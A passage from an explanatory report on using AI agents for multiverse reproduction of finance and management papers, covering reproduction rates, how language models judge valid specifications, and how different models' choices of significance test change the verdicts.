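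A much larger study gives a less favourable picture of finance. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, examined 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a new trading rule that affects some companies and not others. Their agents estimated 62,409 specifications. A main estimate counted as reproduced if it had the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10 and a size close to the original, normally within 25 percent. The agents reproduced 128 of 305 main estimates, or 42 percent.

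On average, 68 percent of a claim's specifications had the same sign as the published result, and 25 percent also had a p-value below 0.10. For 23 percent of the claims, no specification met both conditions. In 50 of 306 papers, a single choice decided the result. In one of these papers, the claim held in 100 percent of specifications with one estimation method, 81 percent with a second and 2 percent with a third.

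The average was low partly because the data were hard to rebuild. Agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers. For the rest, they reconstructed the dataset from current versions of databases that the authors had used years earlier. Agents reproduced 15 of 18 estimates (83 percent) when they had the authors' materials and 39 percent when they did not. Authors who share their materials may also do more careful work, so access to the materials may not explain the whole gap.

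Claims that the agents reproduced held in 41 percent of specifications, compared with 14 percent for claims they did not reproduce. The 41 percent figure is the better guide to robustness, because specifications run on the wrong sample test a different study. The models had probably seen most of these papers in training, but that is unlikely to explain the low rates, because remembering a paper would normally pull an agent towards its published result.

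The finance and cancer figures are not directly comparable. A finance specification counts against a claim if its p-value is 0.10 or higher, even if the estimate barely changes, while Liu and colleagues counted only changes that seemed to threaten a main conclusion.

### Who decides that an alternative is valid

In all three projects, a language model makes the first decision about which alternatives are defensible. Gao and Xiao give it a written rubric based on three conditions from the psychologist Uri Simonsohn and colleagues. A specification must test the same claim as the paper, be statistically valid and not duplicate another specification. The model also applies these conditions to the original authors' choices. In 259 of the 324 finance papers, it excluded at least one of those choices, either by rating it invalid or by fixing that decision at a different option.

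Strict judgments of this kind could make sound papers look fragile, so Gao and Xiao reran the grids with the original authors' options restored. Average support rose only from 23 to 26 percent, so the excluded options explain little of the low average.

However, the restored grids still used the model's method for calculating p-values, which seems to matter more. Among the finance claims that the agents had reproduced, the authors' specification supported the claim in only 81 percent of cases in the grid, mainly because the grid used the model's method instead of the authors'. Support fell to 64 percent when one other choice changed and to 47 percent when three or more did.

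The second run on the ten management papers points to the same weakness. The Claude and OpenAI models gave the same rating to 66 percent of the 334 options that Gao and Xiao could match between the two runs, and the models reached the same overall verdict on six papers. On Papers A, D and H, the models disagreed about how to calculate the p-value, not about the estimates.

Paper H shows how much a result can depend on the choice of significance test. Its treatment was assigned at random, so the Claude model chose to redraw the assignment many times and count how often chance alone produced an effect as large as the observed one. No specification was significant by this test. The OpenAI model chose a wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new datasets by randomly reweighting the prediction errors of whole groups, and the conclusion survived in 38 percent of its specifications. A newer model,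 GPT-6 Astra, also preferred the bootstrap for Paper H. For Papers A and D, it declined to approve any of the available methods for a headline p-value.

The verdict can also change because a model overlooks an option. For Paper I, the Claude model allowed for different trends in the treated and comparison groups in every specification, and the conclusion survived in 10 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed this adjustment, and the conclusion survived in 46 percent of its specifications. A survival rate therefore means little without a record of which model chose the options and the test.

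The finance study ran one such judge once per paper. Random differences in judgment would partly cancel out over 324 papers, but a consistently strict judge would lower all the results, and the study cannot measure by how much. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling the options that several models propose, and letting authors dispute an assessment before anyone publishes it under their names. Pooling would probably have added the missing trend adjustment for Paper I, but it would not have settled which test to use for Paper H.
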